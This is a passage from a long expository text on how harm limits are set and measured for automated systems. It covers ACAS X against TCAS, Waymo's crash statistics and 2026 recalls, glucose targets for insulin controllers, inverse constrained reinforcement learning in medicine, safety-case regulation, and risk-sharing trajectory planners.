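A trial could measure the effect of a limit without removing any patient's protection, by randomly assigning patients to two settings that doctors already consider acceptable. Severe harm would still be too rare for a small study. If a stricter limit halved the rate of severe hypoglycaemia from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Milder hypoglycaemia is common enough for a smaller trial. Given how much patients varied in the trial by Ying and colleagues, about 350 in each group would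 be enough to detect a change of one percentage point in the time spent with glucose between 54 and 70 mg/dL.

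## Vehicles and aircraft in service

Everyday use provides far more experience with a system than a trial in patients can. Airliners carry computers that warn pilots of an imminent collision, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

An onboard collision avoidance system is the last safeguard when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout fail to keep two aircraft apart. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It warns the pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, issues an advisory, such as to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its logic by hand as a large set of rules.

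Its intended successor is ACAS X, a family of systems with versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), helicopters (ACAS Xr) and uncrewed aircraft (ACAS Xu). Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that ACAS X replaces the rules with a table, which gives the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation. Engineers computed the table from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. ACAS X did not learn by trial and error, and it does not learn in flight. For airliners, the calculation works like this:

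1. The engineers describe each situation by the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time left before they are too close horizontally, and any advisory already in force.
2. They set a large cost for a collision and smaller costs for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.
3. For each advisory, a probability model predicts the next situation. It allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for delays in the pilots' response.
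4. The program starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. The expected cost of an advisory is its own cost plus the average cost of the situations that could follow, assuming the best choice in each.
5. The program stores the results in the table.

An early version of this calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). In flight, the system only has to look up the results. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each advisory's penalty over several situations the aircraft might be in, weighted by how likely each one is, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

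An invented example shows how penalties can balance collision risk against nuisance alerts. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 100. Two aircraft are approaching each other at almost the same altitude. An immediate advisory would leave a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 100 + (0.001 × 10,000) = 110 points.

The system could also wait a few seconds. There is an 80% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no advisory, which leaves a 0.05% risk of a near-collision and a penalty of 5. Otherwise the system has to issue a late advisory, which leaves a 0.4% risk and a penalty of 140. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 140 = 32, so the system waits. Waiting avoids four out of five advisories but raises the chance of a near-collision from 0.1% to 0.12%. If the penalty for a near-collision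 were far higher, the extra risk would outweigh the benefit of fewer advisories.

ACAS X therefore minimises an average. Its objective has no CVaR term and sets no limit on the expected number of near-collisions. It resembles a policy trained with a large fixed penalty for harm, and its engineers had to find suitable penalties by experiment. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describe an automated search that computed and simulated many candidate tables. Analysts interrupted the search periodically to revise the objective. Katz and colleagues say this tuning took 15 months.

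Researchers have also proposed deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance, which would not require a finite table of situations. Katz and colleagues say these methods are often brittle. Reinforcement learning has been more useful for testing, where an agent searches for the most likely ways the system could fail.

### Measured against TCAS

Earlier simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. The newer system, ACAS Xa, has to improve on that. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 in simulated encounters that represent about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL modelled the encounters on more than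 12 million hours of radar data.

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit if pilots follow advisories | Baseline | 16–24% greater |
| Safety benefit if one pilot does not | Baseline | About 47% greater |
| Number of advisories | Baseline | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters without a traffic warning at least 5 seconds before the advisory | 71 | 104 |

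TCAS had a known weakness when one pilot did not comply with its advisory, and ACAS Xa's gain in these cases was large. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew obeyed its own advisory to descend. TCAS 7.1 includes a later correction for such cases, but ACAS Xa still did better.

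ACAS Xa issued no advisory in 15% of very close encounters, compared with 3% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL attributes this to encounters in which the aircraft converge very slowly, and found no resulting loss of safety. However, TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), a change to international aviation standards, puts the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20%. If TCAS on both aircraft reduces the risk to 1/62 (1.6%) of its original level, a further 20% reduction would bring it to about 1.3%. Most of the protection therefore comes from having any collision avoidance system. The optimised table adds a smaller safety gain and a much larger reduction in alerts, which matters because pilots may stop trusting a system that often alerts them needlessly.

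Both systems faced the same encounters and simulated pilots, so any difference in results comes from the change of system. The penalties in the objective may account for only part of that difference, because ACAS Xa also uses a probability model and can make more use of the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Engineers can measure the effect of a single penalty by changing it, recomputing the table and running the same encounters again. Developers of a learned driving policy can do the same in principle, but they must retrain the policy after each change.

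The quality of the table depends on the model used to compute it. In the 2012 simulations, an early ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model did not explicitly include these approaches, in which aircraft intentionally fly close together. Engineers later added an option called ACAS Xo for such operations.

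### A system with little service history

Regulators now permit ACAS Xa, but few if any airlines appear to have adopted it. International standards have accepted it as an alternative to TCAS since November 2022. As of September 2023, the FAA had received no applications to certify the equipment, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). Europe approved it in March 2025, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) says it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. The International Federation of Airworthiness has since described ACAS X as artificial intelligence already on commercial aircraft, but did not say how many.

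In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, DC. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the US airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board afterwards recommended ACAS X for new and existing aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* outlines a bill that would set up a committee to consider requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must already carry TCAS.

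An FAA official told investigators that both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress avoidance instructions at low altitude, so either would have given the airliner's pilots only a traffic warning about the helicopter. The choice of objective makes no difference when another rule suppresses the system's advice. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* also reports that a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter would have warned its crew 73 seconds before the collision.

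Collision avoidance also depends on working equipment in both aircraft. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil after the pilots of one failed to notice that their transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's position, was not working. Because of this single fault, neither aircraft received a collision warning.

Mid-air collisions are so rare that service data will probably never confirm the 20% improvement. Airliners now have about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at present traffic levels. Detecting a 20% reduction with 80% probability would take about 3,000 years of traffic under each system. The collision rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but TCAS's contribution cannot be isolated because radar, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same period.

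### What outsiders can see of a driverless taxi's limits

Driverless taxis crash often enough for statistics to be useful, but much less is public about how they make decisions. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs by far the largest US service. The publicly known limits on its cars mostly concern where and when they may drive. Waymo confines them to a mapped area, restricts them in bad weather and has allowed only some of them onto freeways.

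Tesla has limited its service by time of day. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla extended its hours in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm in 2026, and that Elon Musk explained the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night.

Such limits reduce harm by keeping a car away from conditions it handles badly, but they do not change how it drives elsewhere. Readers cannot tell from crash reports and recall notices whether training gave more weight to the worst outcomes or limited expected harm, or how often an onboard check overrides the planned movement. Tesla also redacts most of the important details in its crash reports. Anyone can use a published rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, to calculate the gap a car should keep.

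### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, published a comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same cities. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The researchers started with 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved automated driving systems. Companies must report many minor incidents that human drivers would not report, so the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases and estimated which of the rest would normally have been reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

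A 68% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. If that benchmark is correct, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75% given chance alone. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds uncertainty, but they would have had to miss two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for the advantage to disappear.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars drive. If human drivers crashed equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco, a fleet using the same software and driving only in those two cities would show a 72% reduction with 90% of its miles in Phoenix, but 39% with 90% in San Francisco.

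Critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that driverless taxis operate in limited areas with mild weather, and that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other operators or tell whether the study's 50 crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, were a good record or a terrible one.

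Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may reflect better driving, but the federal government also relaxed its reporting rules in 2025. Until then, scraping the underside of a car while entering a car park could count as a crash.

Waymo also reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would have expected 11 from human drivers. By the rule of three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three such crashes over that distance, which is still 73% below the human figure. But Waymo supplied both the count and the benchmark.

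### Harm from stopping

Most of Waymo's mistakes in serious crashes involved too much caution, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The review covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
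| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

In one of the two crashes without contact, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco that it was not approved to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, another car pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The limit on where the Waymo could drive failed to keep it off the freeway, then contributed to the crash by making it stop there.

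After an accident, a vehicle can cause harm by moving or by staying still. In 2023 another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked with her underneath it, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In November 2025 a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. A fixed rule to pull over or to stay put would repeat one of these mistakes, because the right response depends on whether someone is under the car.

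The review relies on Waymo's own accounts, which may omit details unfavourable to the company. Classifying crashes by which vehicle hit the other can also hide the Waymo's contribution. The driver behind is usually to blame for a rear-end crash, but a car that brakes unexpectedly will be hit from behind more often. Understanding AI identifies a couple of cases in which a Waymo may have braked for something that was not there.

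A review of crashes also misses dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. In several of Waymo's failures in 2026, the cars were not cautious enough but did not crash.

### The recalls of 2026

In April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. On higher-speed roads, its software could detect standing water and slow down but might not stop. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

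The car had detected the water, so the failure was at least partly in how it responded. The software may have had no rule that required it to stop, or it may have had one but estimated that the water was shallow enough to cross. Waymo initially responded by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps, which keeps cars away from floods but does not necessarily improve how they respond to one.

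Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the closed-lane problem caused no collisions or injuries. California had already barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered construction zones, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

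A rule against entering closed lanes works only if the software recognises that a lane is closed. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 closed lanes and recognises 99% of them. Even if it obeys the rule in all of those cases, it will drive into the other 100. A stricter onboard rule would not prevent these errors, and a monitor that uses the same information would record no violations.

A training constraint could help if the simulator records which lanes are closed. Each missed closure would then count against the constraint, so training would favour better recognition of closures. But if the simulator contains only the usual cones and signs, training will not prepare the car for an unusual closure.

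Software can also account for uncertainty when choosing an action, as ACAS X does when it averages penalties over several possible situations. Suppose entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 1,000 points and changing lanes carries a penalty of 10. If the software estimates a 5% chance that the car's lane is closed, the car should change lanes, because staying has an expected penalty of 50 points. This method fails if the software wrongly estimates the chance as near zero. In the case of the hidden officer, the software would need to allow for the possibility that the last instruction no longer applied.

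The recalls also show that every car in a fleet can have the same software error, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. A sudden flood across a city could therefore endanger many cars at once, a risk that crash rates for single cars do not capture. Shared software also makes repairs faster, and Waymo had sent an interim update to the whole fleet by the day of the flood incident.

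However, an update may not solve the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a late-2025 update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update. The update may still have helped, because the fleet may have driven more miles and met more buses afterwards. To find out, investigators would need to compare the number of violations per stopped bus before and after the update.

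### Why a crash rate cannot credit one safeguard

Driverless taxis are not subject to impairment, drowsiness or inattention, which IIHS's president named among the human weaknesses that may explain the result. They also have different sensors from a human driver and a restricted service area, and they may also have a risk-sensitive objective, training constraint or runtime filter. The 68% reduction measures the combined effect of all these differences, not how many crashes, if any, a filter prevented.

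Comparing operators does not isolate the effect of a strict filter, because their vehicles also differ in other ways. Waymo and Zoox use lidar, a laser-based sensor, and Tesla does not. Zoox designs its taxi from scratch, while Waymo adapts existing cars. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that there is not enough data to identify one type of self-driving technology as safer than the rest. Even with more data, a company with a strict filter might be safer because it has better sensors or easier roads.

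Aviation offers a model for disclosure. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, the aircraft broadcasts a record of it, which regulators and researchers can collect. These records showed that most TCAS advisories in the United States occurred during normal, safe flying, and helped engineers reduce unnecessary alerts in ACAS X.

Taxi operators could similarly publish a record of each time an onboard check changed the planned movement, with the original plan, the software version and the miles driven. Researchers could then simulate what would have happened without the change. If a check intervened 1,000 times in a million miles and 20 of the original plans led to a simulated crash, the check would have prevented about 20 crashes, provided that the simulated road users behaved realistically. To measure the effect of the training objective, which these records would not show, developers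 would have to train a second policy without the risk term and run both policies through the same simulated trips.

The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning two versions of the software to cars in the same city at the same time. Both versions would have to be acceptably safe and should differ only in the part being tested. At the crash rate in the IIHS study, each version would have to drive about 37 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of reportable crashes. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, so Waymo's fleet could complete this test in about five months. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 276 million miles per version, or more than three years at that pace, and companies usually update their software long before then.

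## How the permitted level of harm is chosen

Even after a fleet's crash rate has been measured, someone must decide whether it is low enough. Someone must also choose the tail fraction α for a risk-sensitive objective, the cost limit for a constraint and the safety margin for a filter. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose these numbers themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, chose an α of 25% because their simulated car drove best with it, not on the basis of how much risk other road users should have to accept.

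### Expert targets for low glucose

In 2019 an international group of experts recommended unusually precise targets for diabetes patients who wear a glucose sensor. The review *Time in range* lists these targets. The table adds the equivalent time per day.

| Patients | Time in target range | Low glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Over 70% at 70–180 mg/dL | Under 4% below 70 (58 minutes); under 1% below 54 (14 minutes) | Under 25% above 180 (6 hours) |
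| Frail patients | Over 50% at 70–180 mg/dL | Under 1% below 70 (14 minutes) | Under 10% above 250 (2.4 hours) |
| Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes | Over 70% at 63–140 mg/dL | Under 4% below 63 (58 minutes) | Under 25% above 140 (6 hours) |

The limits for frail patients allow less time with low glucose but more time with high glucose than the limits for other patients, so the right balance between the two harms depends on the patient. A developer who trains one policy for everyone has to choose one set of limits or give the policy a way to distinguish the groups.

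The first row can become two cost limits:

1. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day.
2. Each reading below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1. Each reading below 54 also adds 1 to a second, separate cost.
3. The first cost may average at most 4% of 288, or 11.5 a day. The second may average at most 1%, or 2.9 a day.
4. During training, each cost has its own Lagrange multiplier.

These limits can reverse a ranking based on time in range. In the simulated adults described earlier, the agent that weighed risk kept glucose in range for more of the time than PPO without safety measures. But glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 4.2% of the time with that agent, just over the cap, and for 2.2% with PPO, which is within it.

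The conversion also weakens the target, because doctors apply it to each patient, while the constraint limits only the average. Suppose that 90% of patients spend 3% of the time below 70 and the other 10% spend 13%, or more than three hours a day. The average is exactly 4%, so the policy meets its limit even though one patient in ten exceeds it. A chance constraint, such as requiring at least 95% of patients to stay under 4%, would be closer to what the experts intended. However, the developer would have to choose the 95%, since the targets do not include such a figure.

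Many patients do not meet the caps under present care. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring on HbA1c* followed children with type 1 diabetes who received sensors. At the start, 27% met the 4% cap, and two years later 42% did. The share meeting the 1% cap rose from 35% to 46%, but this rise could be due to chance. The caps are therefore goals for good treatment, not limits that current care usually stays within. If no policy can keep a particular child under 4%, training under that limit cannot succeed.

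Clinical guidelines more often give a rule than a permitted rate of breaking it. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) assigned a cost of 1 to each decision that broke sepsis guidelines, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. It limited the average cost to 0.10, which allows one decision in ten to break the guidelines. The study trained policies on two descriptions of the patient's state, with and without this constraint.

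| Policy | Decisions that break the guidelines | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Basic state, no constraint | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Basic state, constraint | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Richer state, no constraint | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Richer state, constraint | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The comparison isolates the constraint's effect well. In both cases, the constraint more than halved violations and lowered estimated value only slightly. But the 10% limit was higher than the clinicians' own violation rate, and both constrained policies stayed well below it. The size of the multiplier probably mattered more than the limit. If the multiplier was fixed, the limit had no effect, because it changed every policy's score by the same amount.

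Even with medical thresholds, someone must decide how to add up different harms. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many of three clinical criteria a simulated sepsis patient breaches at each decision. The main criterion is blood lactate, which rises when tissues receive too little blood. The three criteria have equal weight by default, so breaching all three at one decision point counts the same as breaching one at each of three decision points, although a patient who breaches all three at once may be in much greater danger.

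### What people say they would accept

Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018) describes a study in the journal *Risk Analysis* that asked people what level of risk they would accept from automated vehicles. The study concluded that the public would want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. If human drivers collided on 0.2% of turns at the junction, a 75% reduction would give a limit of 0.05%, the figure used in the earlier example, and an 80% reduction would give 0.04%.

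How safe people say a self-driving car must be depends on what they are asked to compare it with. *Safer than the average human* asked drivers how safe the car would have to be, relative to their own driving, before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one if the price and everything else were equal, or allow such cars on public roads. In each case, most wanted a car safer than they believed themselves to be. Most also rated themselves as better than average, so a car that only beats the average driver may not satisfy them. For example, drivers who believe they crash half as often as average, and want a car safer than themselves, are asking for a crash rate more than 50% below average.

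Whether a system meets the public's standard also depends on which type of harm is counted. Waymo's cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 3.1 times as safe and short of the standard, but they have 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which makes them about 5.3 times as safe and puts them above it. Neither figure measures deaths, so they cannot show whether Waymo meets a standard based on deaths.

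A demanding safety standard can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths over some distance and an automated fleet would cause 500. If a regulator requires a 75% reduction before approving the fleet, the fleet stays off the road, and 500 more people die over that distance than if it had replaced the drivers. But early approval may achieve little if the public rejects a car that is only twice as safe.

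Surveys are therefore better evidence of whether people will accept a technology than of how much harm is justified. The *Risk Analysis* study is also from 2018, when few people had ridden in a driverless taxi, and opinions may have changed since.

### Limits inferred from what clinicians do

A program can also try to infer a limit from experts' behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as working out the unstated constraints that experts follow from records of their decisions. A typical method alternates between fitting a policy and fitting a constraint:

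1. The developers specify a reward, and the program starts with a rough constraint or none.
2. The program trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint.
3. It compares the policy's behaviour with the experts'. Actions that the policy takes much more often than the experts receive a higher cost.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two behave similarly.

The method assumes that experts who pass up an easy reward probably have a good reason. Suppose the reward favours returning blood pressure to normal quickly. The first policy might jump from no vasopressor to the maximum dose in a single step. Clinicians almost never do this, so the program would learn to assign a high cost to sudden jumps in dose.

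*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* infers constraints from past hospital records. Its network, the Constraint Transformer, uses a patient's earlier treatments and measurements because a dose may be dangerous only after a certain history. Records contain few examples of treatment that clinicians consider unsafe, so a second model generates more of them for comparison.

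The paper reports that the method identified unsafe states, made unsafe actions less likely and lowered estimated mortality. But the mortality estimate comes from past records, so it is weak evidence that patients would do better under the inferred constraint.

A more basic objection is that the method treats clinicians' behaviour as the standard of safety. In the guideline study above, clinicians broke the sepsis rules in 7.9% of decisions. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes and others sensible exceptions, but a program that learns from behaviour alone will tend to permit both.

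In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) changed patients' measurements in the data and checked whether an agent's recommended treatment changed in the direction that guidelines require. As lactate rose, one agent reduced the vasopressor dose, which contradicts the guidelines. It may have learned this harmful pattern from patients from whom doctors were withdrawing treatment. A second agent with added safeguards responded correctly. This kind of test can catch errors that a comparison with clinicians' behaviour would miss, but only where a guideline already specifies the right response.

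*Smart Imitator* points out that learning only from patients who recovered still assumes that the decisions in their care were optimal, although a patient can recover despite a bad one. Yan and colleagues argue that agents held close to clinicians' actions inherit a preference for short-term results and may miss treatments that work better over time.

Inference is still useful, because clinicians cannot easily write down every danger they avoid. They could review an inferred constraint as a draft. They would also need to set a limit, because the method assigns a cost to each action but does not determine how much cost is acceptable.

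### Rules that ask for an argument

Regulators might be expected to supply the missing numbers, but they mostly ask manufacturers to justify their own.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the US requirements for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. It sets no limit on the time spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL or on the rate of severe hypoglycaemia. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and show performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". They must also show that the controller stays safe when it loses contact with the sensor or receives values outside the specified range. The label must describe the device's safety, for example by reporting how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the study.

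The classification began with Tandem's Control-IQ, and makers of similar devices can now seek clearance by showing that theirs are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device acts as an informal limit on harm, but that limit can loosen with each new device. Suppose each device is compared only with the one before, in a study too small to detect a 10% increase in severe lows. After seven such increases, the rate would be almost twice the original (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

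For automated driving, the standard IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in each type of situation. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the need for such assumptions with a pedestrian beside the road. A driver knows that the pedestrian could jump in front of the car at any moment, but does not normally plan for it. An automated car that planned for it would have to crawl past everyone on the pavement.

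Developers still have to find the values, and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers ways to choose and validate them. The choice matters because a different value can nearly double the required gap, as with the braking assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. IEEE's working group also excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard, so a car could comply and still hit a pedestrian whom its sensors missed. The group states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

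The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted broader rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the main one as Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Manufacturers must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. They also need a company-wide system for managing safety. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a companion regulation, then in draft, likewise did not set a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in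 service than on pass/fail tests.

Regulators have good reason to ask for an argument, because deaths are too rare for a manufacturer to prove a low rate before sale, and a single crash rate would mean different things on a motorway and in a city centre. But a safety case still contains numbers, which the manufacturer proposes. Two companies could argue persuasively from different levels of acceptable risk, and outsiders could not compare those levels unless regulators published them. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

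### Whose risk counts

A limit on total harm does not determine who suffers it. Suppose that 5% of trips through the junction involve a cyclist, and that the car collides on 1% of those trips and never on the others. Its overall collision rate is 0.05%, exactly the limit, but its rate on trips that involve a cyclist is 20 times the limit. A CVaR objective would not necessarily correct this, because it gives extra weight to the worst trips rather than to the people who bear the most risk.

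Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that considers how risk is shared. At each step it works like this:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass and the angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender.
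2. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. The car might therefore stay behind a group of cyclists instead of overtaking.
3. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress.
4. It follows the best path for one step, then plans again.

The risk score combines several principles. With Rᵢ for the risk to person i and H for harm, three of them are:

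- Total risk: the average of all the Rᵢ
- Equality: the average difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people
- Priority for the worst-off: the greatest possible H, raised to a power γ of at least 1

A fourth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

These principles can conflict. In an invented example, a car must pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car, and can keep closer to either. Risks are in millionths.

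| Path | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Cyclist | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Closer to the oncoming car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |

Minimising total risk favours passing close to the cyclist, while equalising risk favours the other path. The worst-off rule also favours passing close to the cyclist because it is based on how bad a collision could be, regardless of how likely it is, so it does not protect the person at greatest risk.

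The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Here the first two terms are a few millionths, while the third is close to 1, so the third determines the result if all three have equal weight. Even with γ at 10, the two paths differ by about 0.1 on the third term, still far more than they differ on the other two.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Based on the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish one did. Other road users faced significantly less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, although these still bore more risk than people in vehicles. But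 the total harm to other road users in the simulated accidents was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were few accidents to compare.

Risk was probably lower because the planner counted other people at all. None of the three planners minimised only total risk, so the experiment does not show whether the equality and worst-off terms added anything. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility principle.

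A serious argument for using the total is that it counts a given amount of risk as equally bad whoever bears it, and that minimising it minimises expected harm. In the example, the more equal path raises the combined risk from 12 to 15 millionths, so over many trips it would hurt more people. A preference for equality can also make some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose one path gives risks of 1, 1 and 5, and another gives 5, 5 and 5. The first is plainly better, but if the average and the equality term have equal weight, both paths score 5. With any more weight on equality, the planner would choose the second.

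The first objection to using the total is that it doesn't account for who benefits. The passenger chose the trip and gains from it, whereas the cyclist gains nothing and did not agree to a tenfold risk. Cyclists are also a small share of traffic, so even a large increase in their risk barely changes the average. Manufacturers may not correct this on their own, because passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs, according to research cited by Geisslinger and colleagues.

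Considering road users' responsibility could make the division of risk fairer, but a car cannot judge responsibility well. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road with one who is fleeing an attacker. The planner would detect the same movement in both cases.

A separate limit for each group avoids some of these problems. It protects cyclists without rewarding the car for endangering anyone else, and a regulator can check it. But it needs more data. If cyclists are present on 5% of trips, confirming that those trips meet the 0.05% limit takes about 120,000 trips in all, compared with 6,000 for the overall limit.

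Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They say these should come from a social consensus among all road users, and propose studies of users' preferences as the next step. If those studies included only people who expect to ride in the cars, they would leave out the pedestrians and cyclists to whom a selfish planner shifts the risk.
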